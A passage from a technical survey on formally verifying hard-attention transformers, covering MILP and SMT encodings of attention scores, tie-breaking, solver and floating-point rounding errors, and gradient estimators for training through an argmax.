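Liao and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the division from normalization and keeping the rest. On the lane-departure task, their one-layer sparsemax network predicted the direction correctly 98.31% of the time with this version, 98.01% with standard normalization and 98.34% with none. Somani removed normalization from the GPT-2-sized model by replacing each σ with a constant, one at a time, during 5,000 steps of further training. The constants rose from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.3 near the output, so a single value for the whole network would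 have fitted badly.

### Holding one factor constant

The simplest way to make a score linear is to give the head a learned query that is the same for every input, or one learned query for each position. A classifier can use such a head to pick the token that best indicates the class. But the query then cannot depend on the token at its position, so the head cannot use a closing bracket's type to find an opening bracket of the same type.

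The opposite choice is to let the keys depend only on position. A token's content can then determine whether it attends one position back or three, but attention cannot select a position based on the content there. *EcoTransformer* (Gao, Amiraslani and colleagues, 2025) lists Synthesizer among the architectures that replace query-key interaction with learned patterns.

Somani's fixed attention rules, called program heads, need no scores. They made the solver encoding much smaller for a small circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark. The solver needed about 113,000 assertions per connection with piecewise-linear normalization, 66,000 without normalization, and 31,000 once program heads had also replaced the query-key products. The last circuit had different connections from the other two, so its figure is only roughly comparable.

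### Making the factors discrete

If a query and a key each represent one of six symbols, the score can take only 36 values, which fit in a table. Each symbol becomes a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the symbol. An MILP encoding gives each table entry a nonnegative variable t. The variables in each row must add up to the query vector's entry for that row's symbol, and the variables in each column must add up to the key vector's entry for that column's symbol. These constraints force exactly one t to be 1, and the score is the table entry for that t. A head with 16 tokens has 256 query-key pairs, so it needs 256 × 36 = 9,216 such variables.

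Transformer Programs use categorical variables for this reason. The drawback is that everything the head reads must be discrete, so a network must first sort pixels or sensor readings into categories, and training must handle discrete choices throughout the network.

Quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of levels, is less drastic, and only one of the two factors needs it. A 4-bit key coordinate equals b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃, where each b is 0 or 1, so its product with q is b₀q + 2b₁q + 4b₂q + 8b₃q. Each term multiplies q by a binary variable, so the linear constraints that copy values can represent it exactly if q has known bounds.

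If both factors are quantized, another trick is available. Brännvall and Stoian (2023), in *The Inhibitor*, describe it for computing on encrypted data, where multiplying two encrypted numbers is expensive. It uses the identity

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

The sum and difference of two integers from 0 to 15 can each take 31 values, so two tables of 31 entries can replace one table of 256.

Coarse rounding discards small differences between keys and makes ties common. In the extreme case, where all coordinates are −1 or 1, the dot product of two vectors with 8 coordinates has only nine possible values. The tie-breaking rule then determines many selections.

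### Scores from distances and sums

Gao and colleagues connect dot products to distances through the identity

q · k = ½(‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − ‖q − k‖²)

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the argmax. If all keys have the same length, the highest-scoring key is the one nearest to the query.

A designer can then replace the usual distance with the Manhattan distance |q₁ − k₁| + |q₂ − k₂| + …, which is piecewise linear. Each absolute value needs one binary variable for the sign of the difference, unless the bounds on that term's q and k do not overlap, in which case the sign is known in advance. In the 16-token network, 16,384 absolute values replace the 16,384 products. There are eight times as many absolute values as selection variables.

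A plain sum such as a · q + b · k does not work as a score, because the query's term is the same for every key and cancels when keys are compared, so the head is left with a fixed query. The sum has to pass through a nonlinear step first, for example several ReLU units whose outputs are added with learned weights.

Somani sketches a broader family of attention operators without query-key products. Each key-value pair contributes a term φ(q, kⱼ, vⱼ), and a function ρ turns the sum of these terms into the output. In one version, φ is a relevance u(q, kⱼ) times a content v(kⱼ, vⱼ), and all functions are built from linear maps, piecewise-linear functions and true-or-false tests. A relevance that varies continuously can introduce a new product, but a relevance of 0 or 1 only switches the content on or off. In the 0-or-1 case, each key passes or fails its own test, so a query may select several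 keys or none. Program heads are the only members of this family that Somani built.

Researchers have tested distance scores mostly to save energy or to compute on encrypted data, and with soft weights rather than argmax. Gao and colleagues kept softmax and compared distance scores with dot products on four language benchmarks. With one setting for all four, accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.9 percentage points. But the models were weak, and the dot-product baseline scored only 29.0% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing gives 25%.

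Brännvall and Stoian found no significant difference on four small tasks. Their design also replaces softmax. It subtracts the distance from each value, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The whole attention step is therefore piecewise linear without any argmax, and it still has a gradient for training. A verifier has to handle one ReLU for each coordinate of each key's value. With 16 keys and values of length 8, that is 128 ReLUs per query, compared with 16 selection variables for hard attention.

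In a larger test, Zhang and Brannvall (2025, *InhibiDistilbert*) trained a version of this design to imitate DistilBERT, a six-layer language model. Accuracy on film reviews stayed at 92.8%, but the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 77.0 to 74.5. The largest drop, from 51.3 to 40.0, was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

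### What the products cost in practice

Liao and colleagues kept the products of unknowns in their exact encoding of the lane-departure network. The network had about 1,600 neurons, used queries and keys of length 4, and took 14 features per time step. With the best combination of speed-ups, Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, took between 60 and 644 seconds for each of the five inputs on 18 processor threads. Without the speed-ups, one run found neither a solution nor a useful lower bound in an hour.

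Query-key products account for little of this time. Because only the last time step varied, 81 of each head's 100 scores were constants and 18 were linear. Only the last token's score for itself multiplied two unknowns, giving eight products across the two heads. Most of the roughly 700 quadratic constraints must therefore have come from elsewhere. The sparsemax encoding multiplies scores by the sorting matrix, divides by the number of nonzero weights and multiplies weights by values. Argmax requires none of these operations, so a hard-attention version of the same question should be easier. If all ten steps varied, however, the scores would contain 800 products of unknowns.

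Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five feed-forward networks of similar size, then used the solver to check whether each was robust to total changes of up to 0.01 on 20 inputs. The transformers were robust in 69 of 100 cases, compared with all 100 for the feed-forward networks.

Exact methods have not scaled to larger networks. Hallsworth's thesis, *Mixed-Integer Non-linear Formulation for Optimisation over Trained Transformer Models*, reports globally optimal solutions for small transformers in under three minutes, but the method quickly became impractical as the models grew. Somani found that directly encoding circuits from the GPT-2-sized model was intractable because of products between vectors of width 768.

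Shi and colleagues made more progress by combining linear bounds with branching. They verified small softmax vision transformers against pixel changes of up to 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They first removed images that a basic verifier could already certify and images for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images they verified:

| Network | Images | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all nonlinear steps |
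|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branching on ReLUs accounts for nearly all the improvement, and branching on everything else, including products, adds only one or two images per network. This may be because the pixel changes are small. Halving both ranges in a product divides the error of its planes by four, so the planes are already tight when the region is small. Branching on products would probably help more in larger regions.

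Better planes can also reduce the need to branch. After *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced linear bounds for attention, verifiers typically used one fixed lower and one fixed upper plane per product. Any weighted average of a product's two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper planes, so a verifier can adjust the weights to suit the property. Huang and colleagues tuned their bounds this way or with a related quadratic construction, and verified 85% of the cases that earlier methods could not. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as before on six-layer sentiment classifiers, but gained little on one-layer models.

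Both studies used softmax networks, but hard attention computes the same query-key products. Before branching, a verifier could use the improved planes to bound the difference between two keys' scores and exclude keys that cannot have the highest score.

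## Ties, strict inequalities and rounding

The three keys in the example have scores x, 1 − x and 0.4 and values 2, −1 and 5. The head copies −1 when x is just below 0.5 and 2 when x is just above it, so the output jumps by 3 however small the step across 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the first two keys tie and the output depends on the tie-breaking rule.

ReLU networks don't have this problem. Both cases of a ReLU output 0 at z = 0, so a verifier can include the boundary in both. The same works for a maximum, because tied inputs are equal. But an attention head copies the value attached to the key it selects, and tied keys can have very different values.

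Ties are harmless only when the tied keys also have the same value. Bollig constructs a head with this property to find the largest number in a sequence. Its query is constant, and each number is both key and value, so leftmost-hard and average-hard attention give the same output.

### How large a gap protects the choice

Suppose position a has the highest score and leads every rival b by at least the score gap γ. If every score then moves by at most δ, position a loses at most δ and the rival gains at most δ. The new lead is at least

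(sₐ − δ) − (s_b + δ) = (sₐ − s_b) − 2δ ≥ γ − 2δ

The choice is therefore unchanged whenever γ > 2δ. If γ = 2δ, the two positions can tie, and if γ is smaller, the runner-up can win. For the scores (3, 7, 4, 6), the gap is 1, so position 2 still wins if every score moves by less than 0.5.

This condition holds whatever changes the scores, but it can be pessimistic. At x = 0.3 the three keys score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, so key 2 leads by 0.3. No score changes faster than x, so the condition guarantees that key 2 still wins if x changes by less than 0.15. But key 2 keeps winning until x = 0.5, because its closest rival at x = 0.3 has a constant score.

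### Why MILP cannot state a tie-breaking rule

The leftmost rule requires the selected key to score strictly higher than every earlier key, and the rightmost rule requires it to score strictly higher than every later key. MILP constraints can use only ≤, ≥ and =, so they cannot express either strict inequality.

Adding variables does not remove this limitation. Once the solver fixes the 0-or-1 variables, the remaining constraints describe a region that includes its boundary, and any finite union of such regions also includes its boundary. But the leftmost rule selects key 2 for 0 ≤ x < 0.5, a range that excludes its upper endpoint.

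To compare the alternatives, suppose x ranges from 0 to 0.5 and the property requires an output of at most 0. Below 0.5, key 2 has the highest score and the output is −1. At 0.5, the leftmost rule outputs 2, which violates the property, while the rightmost rule outputs −1, which satisfies it.

### Letting the solver choose

The big-M constraints already let the solver pick any of the tied keys. At x = 0.5 it can pick key 1, so it reports a violation. The violation is real under the leftmost rule but a false alarm under the rightmost rule. The solver cannot miss a violation, because the key the network selects is always one of the tied keys. A proof therefore covers every rule that picks a single tied key, even if different heads use different rules.

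Running the network on the reported input exposes a false alarm. The software that Lee and colleagues use for Transformer Programs then excludes that input and searches again. After twenty attempts it stops, and the result is inconclusive. With continuous inputs, excluding one point at a time may never finish, because ties can occur along a whole line or surface.

Many ties cause no false alarm. If x could go up to 0.6, the output would be 2 at x = 0.51 under either rule, so the alarm at x = 0.5 would correspond to a real violation nearby. For a single head, false alarms mostly occur when the tie is at the edge of the region, or when two keys have equal scores over a whole area, as two copies of the same token might.

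Free choice works badly for heads that rely on ties. Jerad and colleagues point out that a head copies the previous token if it gives all earlier tokens the same score and breaks ties to the right. An encoding with free choice would let the solver pick any earlier token instead.

### Requiring a margin

Another option is to replace sⱼ > sₖ with sⱼ ≥ sₖ + ε for a small constant ε. With ε = 0.01, the leftmost rule selects key 2 if x ≤ 0.495 and key 1 if x ≥ 0.5, so the solver correctly finds the violation at 0.5. The rightmost rule selects key 1 only if x ≥ 0.505, so the solver correctly proves the property.

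The leftmost encoding allows no selection when x is between 0.495 and 0.5, so those inputs drop out of the check without warning. Suppose a user asks whether the output is at least 0 for every x from 0.496 to 0.499. The real output is −1 throughout, but the solver finds no feasible point and reports that the property holds.

Requiring the margin over every rival, not just where the rule is strict, also excludes x = 0.5, so the solver would miss the leftmost violation in the original question. A second check can cover the excluded inputs by letting the solver choose freely wherever some query's gap is below ε.

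### Whole-number scores and exact fractions

If all scores are whole numbers, sⱼ > sₖ means the same as sⱼ ≥ sₖ + 1, so requiring a margin of 1 excludes no valid cases. Suppose x must be a multiple of 0.1, and let n = 10x. Multiplying the scores by 10 keeps their order and gives n, 10 − n and 4. Under the leftmost rule, key 2 wins only if 10 − n ≥ n + 1, so it wins up to n = 4. Key 1 wins at n = 5, and the solver finds this violation. Under the rightmost rule, key 1 could win only if n ≥ 11 − n, which is impossible for n ≤ 5, so the solver proves the property.

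When scores are whole numbers, the encoder can also build the tie-breaking rule into them by replacing sⱼ with N·sⱼ − j, where N is the number of keys. Positions differ by at most N − 1, so a key that led by 1 or more still leads, and tied keys now rank from left to right. At n = 5 the three keys score 14, 13 and 9, so key 1 wins without a tie.

An SMT solver that works with exact fractions accepts strict inequalities directly. Under the leftmost rule, it returns x = 1/2 with an output of 2. Under the rightmost rule, it returns "unsatisfiable", because x ≤ 1/2 contradicts x > 1 − x. Exact fractions can grow to many digits, which slows the solver.

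| Encoding | Leftmost rule (property fails) | Rightmost rule (property holds) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver chooses among tied keys | Finds the violation | False alarm |
| Margin of 0.01 over every rival | Misses the violation | Proves the property, but omits inputs above 0.495 |
| Margin of 0.01 only where the rule is strict | Finds the violation, but omits inputs between 0.495 and 0.5 | Proves the property |
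| Whole-number scores with a margin of 1 (x in steps of 0.1) | Finds the violation | Proves the property |
| SMT with exact fractions | Finds the violation | Proves the property |

### The nearest-match rule

Ties are routine in Transformer Programs because a head that copies a symbol scores each key 1 if it matches the query and 0 otherwise, so all matches tie. Friedman, Wettig and Chen, who introduced the design in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), made these heads copy from the nearest match by multiplying each score by a bias that depends on the distance between query and key. In a sequence of length N, the bias falls from 1 at distance 1 to 1/N at distance N. The query's own position also gets 1/N, so a query attends to its own position only if no other key matches. If no key matches, the first token's score rises by 1, so the head attends to that token by default.

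For example, suppose there are eight tokens, the bias falls in equal steps, and the query is at position 4. If positions 3, 4 and 6 match, they score 1, 1/8 and 7/8, so the head copies from position 3. Multiplying these scores by 8 gives whole numbers, so requiring a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to requiring a strict inequality.

Two matches at equal distance on opposite sides still tie. If only positions 2 and 6 match, both score 7/8. The published formula does not specify which one is selected, so the result depends on the argmax implementation. NumPy's argmax returns the first of the tied entries, which would be position 2. The network compares biased scores, while the extracted program searches for the closest match, so a verifier needs to check how each handles ties. Letting the solver choose between the two positions is safe in either case.

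Such ties are fairly common. Suppose a query at the middle of seven random tokens, drawn from six symbols, attends to the nearest copy of one particular symbol. The nearest copies on the two sides are equally close about 6% of the time. A causal mask prevents these ties because every visible key is at a different distance. Lee and colleagues used causal masks only for their two bracket-matching tasks and let heads attend in both directions on the other seven.

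The encoder can also avoid scores. If the code breaks ties to the left, the query at position 4 of seven checks positions 3, 5, 2, 6, 1, 7 and 4 in that order. It copies from the first match, or from position 1 if there is none. An SMT formula can state this as a chain of if-then-else conditions. In MILP, let mⱼ be 1 if position j matches. The selection variable zⱼ then satisfies zⱼ ≤ mⱼ, and zⱼ ≤ 1 − mₖ for every position k earlier in the list. Another selection variable represents the default and can be 1 only if every m is 0. All these variables are binary, so the encoding is exact without a margin.

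### Encoding average-hard attention

Average-hard attention depends on the whole set of tied keys. Let mⱼ be 1 if key j is in that set and 0 otherwise, and let at least one m be 1. The output o is the average of the selected values, which means that

m₁(o − v₁) + … + mₙ(o − vₙ) = 0

This form avoids dividing by the number of tied keys. Each product has a binary factor, so the linear constraints used earlier for copying values represent it exactly.

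The scores must also determine m. If y is the highest score, the constraints y ≥ sⱼ and y ≤ sⱼ + M(1 − mⱼ) ensure that only top-scoring keys enter the set. Including all of them also requires sⱼ < y whenever mⱼ = 0. This inequality is strict, so MILP again needs a margin or whole-number scores, while an SMT formula can express it exactly.

Without the strict condition, the solver can average any nonempty subset of the tied keys. At x = 0.5 in the example, the possible outputs are then 2, −1 and their average, 0.5. Average-hard attention outputs 0.5, which violates "at most 0" but satisfies "at most 1". The looser encoding would wrongly report a violation of "at most 1" because it also allows the output 2.

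Letting the solver pick a single tied key does not cover average-hard attention. Suppose the tied values are −1 and 1, and a later layer takes the absolute value of the output. Picking either key gives 1, but averaging their values gives 0.

Average-hard attention is also the variant most sensitive to numerical error. The score gap at a tie is 0, so the 2δ condition gives no guarantee there, and the slightest error can replace the average with a single value.

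### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers themselves use floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, so they accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi allows a constraint to be off by 10⁻⁶ and a binary variable to differ from a whole number by 10⁻⁵. A margin ε smaller than the tolerance has no reliable effect. Large constants magnify the problem. With M = 1,000, a selection variable of 0.99999 counts as 1, yet it allows a key to be selected with a score 0.01 below another key's. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to find.

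If the tolerance causes the solver to report a false violation, running the network on the reported input reveals the mistake. A rounding error in a bound is more serious when it makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real violation, because then there is no input to test.

Zombori and colleagues designed a network in 2021 to trigger such errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested several verifiers on it in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Three that rely on optimization, including MIPVerify by Tjeng and colleagues, missed the problem, and a fourth hit a Gurobi error. Verifiers based only on bound propagation and branching detected the problem whenever the test applied to them.

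### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a solver without rounding errors proves properties of the real-number model, while the deployed network runs in floating point, where the order of addition can change a result. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. Suppose this sum is the score of key 1, key 2 scores 0.6, and ties go to the rightmost key. In exact arithmetic the keys tie and key 2 is selected, but a computer that adds from left to right selects key 1. On parallel hardware, the order of addition can vary between runs.

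Lower precision can create ties as well. One program that Lee and colleagues examined ranks symbols by frequency. For one input, its two highest class scores were 13.77100 and 13.76628. Near 14, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so the scores stay distinct. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the spacing is 0.0625, so both scores round to 13.75 and the tie-breaking rule determines the answer.

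Rounding can also reverse the order of two values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but can in 32-bit arithmetic. If a head's scores passed through it, a slightly lower score could end up above a higher one. The study tests whether general software verifiers can check a network's code directly, including its floating-point types. Earlier attempts had mixed results.

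### Attacks through rounding error

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claim that a pretrained network was robust. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Szász and colleagues hid backdoors that respond to the computing environment rather than the input. One backdoor uses a neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. They connected this neuron to a digit classifier so that one of the two results scrambled its predictions. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

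Three other backdoors responded to the order of addition. With one of them, the same network on the same GPU scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. All ten missed the precision backdoor. Of the three order backdoors, all ten detected the easiest, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest, though it did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. A verifier that misses a backdoor may still be right about the real-number model. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness, as opposed to practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed network can produce.

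These experiments used deliberately malicious ReLU networks, whose weights ordinary training is unlikely to produce. But with hard attention, a near-tie between keys with different values can turn a rounding error into a large change even without a planted neuron. How often this happens depends on the trained network's score gaps.

### Covering rounding in the encoding

The 2δ condition suggests a way to cover rounding errors. If rounding changes each score by at most δ, the deployed network can only select a key whose real-number score is within 2δ of the highest. The encoder can therefore relax the selection constraint to

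sⱼ + 2δ + Mⱼₖ(1 − zⱼ) ≥ sₖ

and let the solver choose among all such keys. With δ = 0.01 in the example, key 1 becomes available at x = 0.49. The solver can then prove that the output is at most 0 for x up to 0.48, but not up to 0.5. The solver follows each possible choice separately, so δ in later layers needs to cover only the small errors along that path, not the jump from choosing another key.

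A standard bound gives δ. For a query and a key with d coordinates, the rounding error of their dot product is at most about d × u × (|q₁k₁| + … + |q_d k_d|), where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With 8 coordinates and absolute products that add up to 10, δ is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so any gap above 10⁻⁵ is safe. If all the arithmetic is in bfloat16, δ is about 0.31 and the gap must exceed 0.63. Errors already present in the query and the keys add to δ.

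This bound holds for every order of addition. For the neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, it allows an error of about 6, which covers both possible results, 0 and 1. Ordinary interval arithmetic is tighter but follows one order, and Szász and colleagues prove that it can miss the results of other orders. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Interval bounds are sound if the deployed computation is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

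*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for another kind of certificate, which relies on a limit to how fast the output can change with the input. A head whose output jumps has no such limit, but its scores do over a bounded region, so similar bounds could help estimate how far the scores move.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error is bounded. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a fixed unit, and adding them gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows. If a head's scores are whole numbers computed with integer arithmetic, every machine using the same tie-breaking rule selects the same key, and the solver's margin of 1 describes that choice exactly.

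## Training through an argmax: straight-through gradients, Gumbel noise and annealing

The encodings so far require a trained hard-attention network, but ordinary training can't produce one directly. Gradient descent reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, by adjusting each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. A small change in an attention score usually doesn't change the argmax choice, so the loss stays the same and the gradient gives no direction in which to move the score.

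Suppose a query has scores (2, 1, 0) over three positions with values (1, 4, 0). Hard attention selects the first position, so the output is 1. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.9 leaves the output at 1, but raising it past 2 makes the output jump to 4. The gradient of the output with respect to each score is therefore 0 everywhere except at ties, where it does not exist. Training can still improve the head's values, because the output is the selected value, but it cannot improve the queries and keys.

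Softmax at temperature 1 gives the weights (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and an output o of 1.64. At temperature τ, the gradient of this output with respect to score j is

pⱼ(vⱼ − o) / τ

where pⱼ is the weight and vⱼ the value. For the second score it is 0.245 × (4 − 1.64) ≈ 0.58. It is positive because position 2 holds a value above the current average. The training methods below all get a usable signal from a smoother version of the choice.

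### Averaging over random choices

A head can pick a position at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities. Each pick copies the value from a single position, as hard attention does, but the expected loss changes smoothly with the scores and so has a gradient that the estimators can approximate. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate and that gradient, and its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average.

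Exact summation runs the rest of the network once for every possible pick, weights each loss by the pick's probability and differentiates the total. The resulting gradient has no bias and no variance. In the example it gives 0.58 for the average output. One query over 16 keys needs only 16 runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of queries.

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, samples one pick and multiplies the resulting loss by the gradient of the pick's log-probability. It has no bias either, but its variance is high. When it estimates the gradient of the average output with respect to the second score, it returns one of three numbers:

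- −0.24 if it samples position 1, which happens 67% of the time
- 3.02 if it samples position 2 (24%)
- 0 if it samples position 3 (9%)

The estimates average 0.58, but their standard deviation is 1.39, and two in three have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline, here the average output of 1.64, from each sampled output keeps the average estimate at 0.58 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.69. In *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections*, Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio (2017) used either REINFORCE or the straight-through estimator to train a network that reads a single memory cell at each step, an early relative of hard attention.

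### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the argmax in the forward pass and the softmax gradient in the backward pass. If h is the one-hot vector of the hard choice and p the vector of softmax weights, a program computes the attention weights as

h + p − stopgrad(p)

The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, which leaves h. The backward pass treats the argument of stopgrad as a constant, so only the gradient of p remains. In the example, the head outputs 1 and the second score receives a gradient of 0.58. Training always runs the hard model, and the argmax version adds no sampling noise.

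The estimator can favor a worse position because it uses the slope of the loss at the current output to predict the effect of a jump to another output. Suppose the correct output is 2 and the loss is the squared error. Position 1 has a value of 1 and is the best choice, with a loss of 1, while positions 2 and 3 both give a loss of 4. When position 1 is selected, the loss slopes downward as the output increases, so training raises the score of position 2, which has a larger value of 4. Once position 2 wins, the output jumps to 4, the slope reverses and training lowers that score again. The scores of positions 1 and 2 end up hovering around a tie.

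Random picks don't remove this error. Averaged over picks, the straight-through gradient of the loss with respect to the second score is −0.41, while the true gradient is +0.49, so descent using the straight-through gradient raises the score when it should lower it. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes the straight-through gradient as an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the true gradient. This approximation is exact when the loss is linear in the attention weights, but can point the wrong way when the loss curves sharply between one choice and another.

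ReinMax, a 2023 refinement, averages the slopes at both ends of the jump. This gives the correct average of 0.49 in the example because the loss is quadratic. However, ReinMax has higher variance than straight-through. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on a small image model with discrete internal variables. The paper then uses techniques based on Gumbel noise to reduce ReinMax's variance. On a model with eight variables of 64 options each, the test loss was 115.5 for straight-through, 103.4 for ReinMax and 102.8 for the better of the paper's two new estimators.

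*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that a biased gradient is good enough for optimization if it gives a useful descent direction. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained one network to describe an image in discrete symbols and another to pick that image out of 128. After 400 updates, a straight-through gradient with Gumbel noise made an acute angle with the true gradient more than 99% of the time, so a small enough step would reduce the loss.

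### Gumbel noise

The Gumbel-max trick uses an argmax to make a random pick. For each position, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds the noise −log(−log u) to the score. It then selects the position with the highest total. Each position is selected with exactly its softmax probability, which is 24.5% for position 2 in the example. The randomness comes only from the noise, and the argmax is the only step without a useful gradient.

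Gumbel-softmax replaces that argmax with a softmax at temperature τ. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced it, along with a straight-through version. With noise (0.5, 2, −0.3), the totals are (2.5, 3, −0.3). At τ = 1, Gumbel-softmax gives the weights (0.37, 0.61, 0.02) and outputs the mixture 2.80, while the straight-through version copies position 2 and outputs 4. Both use 0.73 as the gradient of the output with respect to the second score, but only the straight-through version passes a hard choice to the rest of the network.

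Noise also keeps the average gradient from vanishing at low temperatures. Without noise, the example's gradient at τ = 0.1 is about 0.0014. With noise, most draws still give a gradient near 0, but a draw that brings positions 1 and 2 to a tie gives 7.5. These rare large gradients bring the average close to 0.58. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the bias and raises the variance. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows the reduced bias in an experiment where the average of many estimates at τ = 0.1 closely matched the exact gradient. For the straight-through version, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves a bound on the bias that includes a term proportional to the difference between the hard forward value and the soft backward value.

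Training with Gumbel noise can also widen score gaps. When one of two positions leads by 1, the noise reverses the choice 27% of the time, but with a lead of 5 this falls to 0.7%. If these reversals cause mistakes, the network can reduce its loss by increasing the lead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a consistent result for networks in which each unit learns to be one logic gate. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, networks trained with Gumbel noise had almost the same accuracy before and after each unit was fixed to one gate. Adding a straight-through forward pass narrowed the remaining difference but slowed convergence.

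Whether a network must be trained with hard choices depends on the task. Jang and colleagues trained an image model with 20 internal variables, each with ten options, and tested it with discrete choices. The test loss was 101.5 for Gumbel-softmax, which had trained only on mixtures, 107.8 for its straight-through version, 110.9 for plain straight-through and 110.6 for REINFORCE. But in the communication game, Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20% when networks trained on mixtures had to use discrete symbols. They attribute the drop to the receiver, which reads symbols one after another and behaves differently when they become discrete.

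They therefore used the straight-through version. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge, although it did better when messages contained only one symbol. At test time, choosing the most probable symbol worked slightly but consistently better than sampling. A hard-attention network likewise drops the noise after training and uses the plain argmax.

| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass | Bias | Variance | Hard choices in training? |
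|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact summation | Every choice in turn | Gradient of the average loss | None | None | Yes, all of them |
| REINFORCE | One sampled choice | Loss times the gradient of the log-probability | None | High | Yes |
| Straight-through with argmax | Highest-scoring choice | Softmax gradient | Can reverse the sign | No sampling noise | Yes |
| Gumbel-softmax | Noisy mixture | Gradient of that mixture | Falls with temperature | Rises as temperature falls | No |
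| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | One sampled choice | Gradient of the noisy mixture | Depends on the hard–soft mismatch | Rises as temperature falls | Yes |
| Annealed softmax | Mixture that sharpens over time | Gradient of that mixture | High at first | No sampling noise | Only approximately, near the end |

### Temperature annealing and its two failures

Temperature annealing trains an ordinary soft model, with or without Gumbel noise, and lowers τ as training proceeds. At the end, an argmax replaces the softmax. The example without noise shows why neither a high nor a low temperature works throughout:

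| Temperature | Weights | Soft output | Gradient for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | 1.70 | 0.077 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 1.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005) | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | (0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002) | 1.0001 | 0.0014 |

At a high temperature, the network can learn to rely on mixtures that the hard model can't form. If the correct output is again 2, weights of 2/3 on position 1 and 1/3 on position 2 produce it exactly, so the soft loss is 0. The hard model copies position 1 and outputs 1, so it has a loss of 1, which can't be detected from the soft loss.

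At a low temperature, the soft model is nearly hard from the start, but its gradients nearly vanish. In the example, where the score gap is 1, the gradient at τ = 0.1 is about 1/400 of its value at τ = 1. If the initial scores favor the wrong position, training can barely correct them.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, a 2026 study of bridge maintenance, shows the problems with both high and low temperatures in decision trees with soft branches. With the temperature fixed at 100, the soft tree scored 46.90% and its hardened version 27.05%. With a low temperature from the start, the tree did not learn effectively. Annealing the temperature down to 0.01 brought the soft and hard scores close together and gave satisfactory performance, though starting unnecessarily high could reduce performance.

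*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) varied the length of annealing while training a network for 100,000 steps to represent programs as discrete symbols. Accuracy was 0 when annealing lasted for the first 1,000 steps, 0.41 when it lasted for 5,000, and 1.00 for all durations from 10,000 to 100,000. The task was small, but the result suggests that annealing needs a minimum duration rather than a finely tuned one.

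The shape of the schedule can matter too. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax to choose which weights to keep in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Exponential annealing, which cools quickly at first and slowly later, worked better than linear annealing on both text prediction and downstream tasks. Jang and colleagues also cooled exponentially, but stopped at τ = 0.5 in one experiment, and in another they held τ at 1 and didn't need annealing.

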